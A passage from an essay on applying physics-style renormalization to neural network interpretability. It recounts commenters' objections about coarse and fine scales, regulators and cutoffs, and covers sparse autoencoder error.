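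It isn't clear which end of the process is coarse. The 2025 roadmap described the data as coarse and the trained representation as fine. Brill, who later co-wrote the 2026 paper, objected that a network that turns a picture into a label throws detail away, so the input should be the fine end. The reply was that both can be right, because training adds finer structure to a representation, while processing an input can be seen either as discarding detail or as refining features. This is reasonable, but it means that the term "irrelevant feature" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process and its direction.

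A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* asked whether the approach assumes that a network is much the same throughout, like a metal, when it may be closer to a tiger, with specialized organs. The authors replied that physicists studying a metal with impurities can treat the nearest few impurities individually and average over the distant ones as noise. Likewise, one might explain a particular behaviour with a few specific circuits and a statistical description of everything else. This is one of the programme's more concrete ideas, though the post includes no experiment to support it.

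Another commenter, a field theorist, asked what serves as the regulator. In particle physics, some calculations add up contributions at every energy and give infinity. A regulator makes the sum finite, for instance by ignoring energies above a cutoff Λ. The answer then depends on Λ, so physicists adjust another constant, g₀, to compensate. Suppose a measured strength of 5 equals g₀ + ln Λ. Then g₀ must be 0.4 if Λ = 100 and −1.9 if Λ = 1,000. Predictions that use the measured value of 5 are the same either way. The field theorist argued that without a regulator and a reason for choosing it, there is nothing to renormalize.

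The authors replied that they also had lattices in mind, where one can group sites into blocks in many ways. The field theorist counts the lattice itself as a regulator. The authors agreed that the main open question was how to find natural cutoffs for networks and work out how several of them interact.

The ridge calculation for fixed kernels meets this objection because its cutoff separates learnable modes from unlearnable ones, and the ridge rises to make up for the modes removed. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary size also acts as a cutoff, but nothing in the remaining description changes to account for what it leaves out. In the same discussion, one author suggested modelling the difference between a network and its interpretation as approximately Gaussian noise, instead of only measuring its size, which would be a step towards a proper correction. But Engels and colleagues found that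 part of a sparse autoencoder's error can be predicted from the activations, so the error isn't independent noise. Even a correct Gaussian model would only describe the error's typical size, and a worst-case guarantee needs an upper bound.
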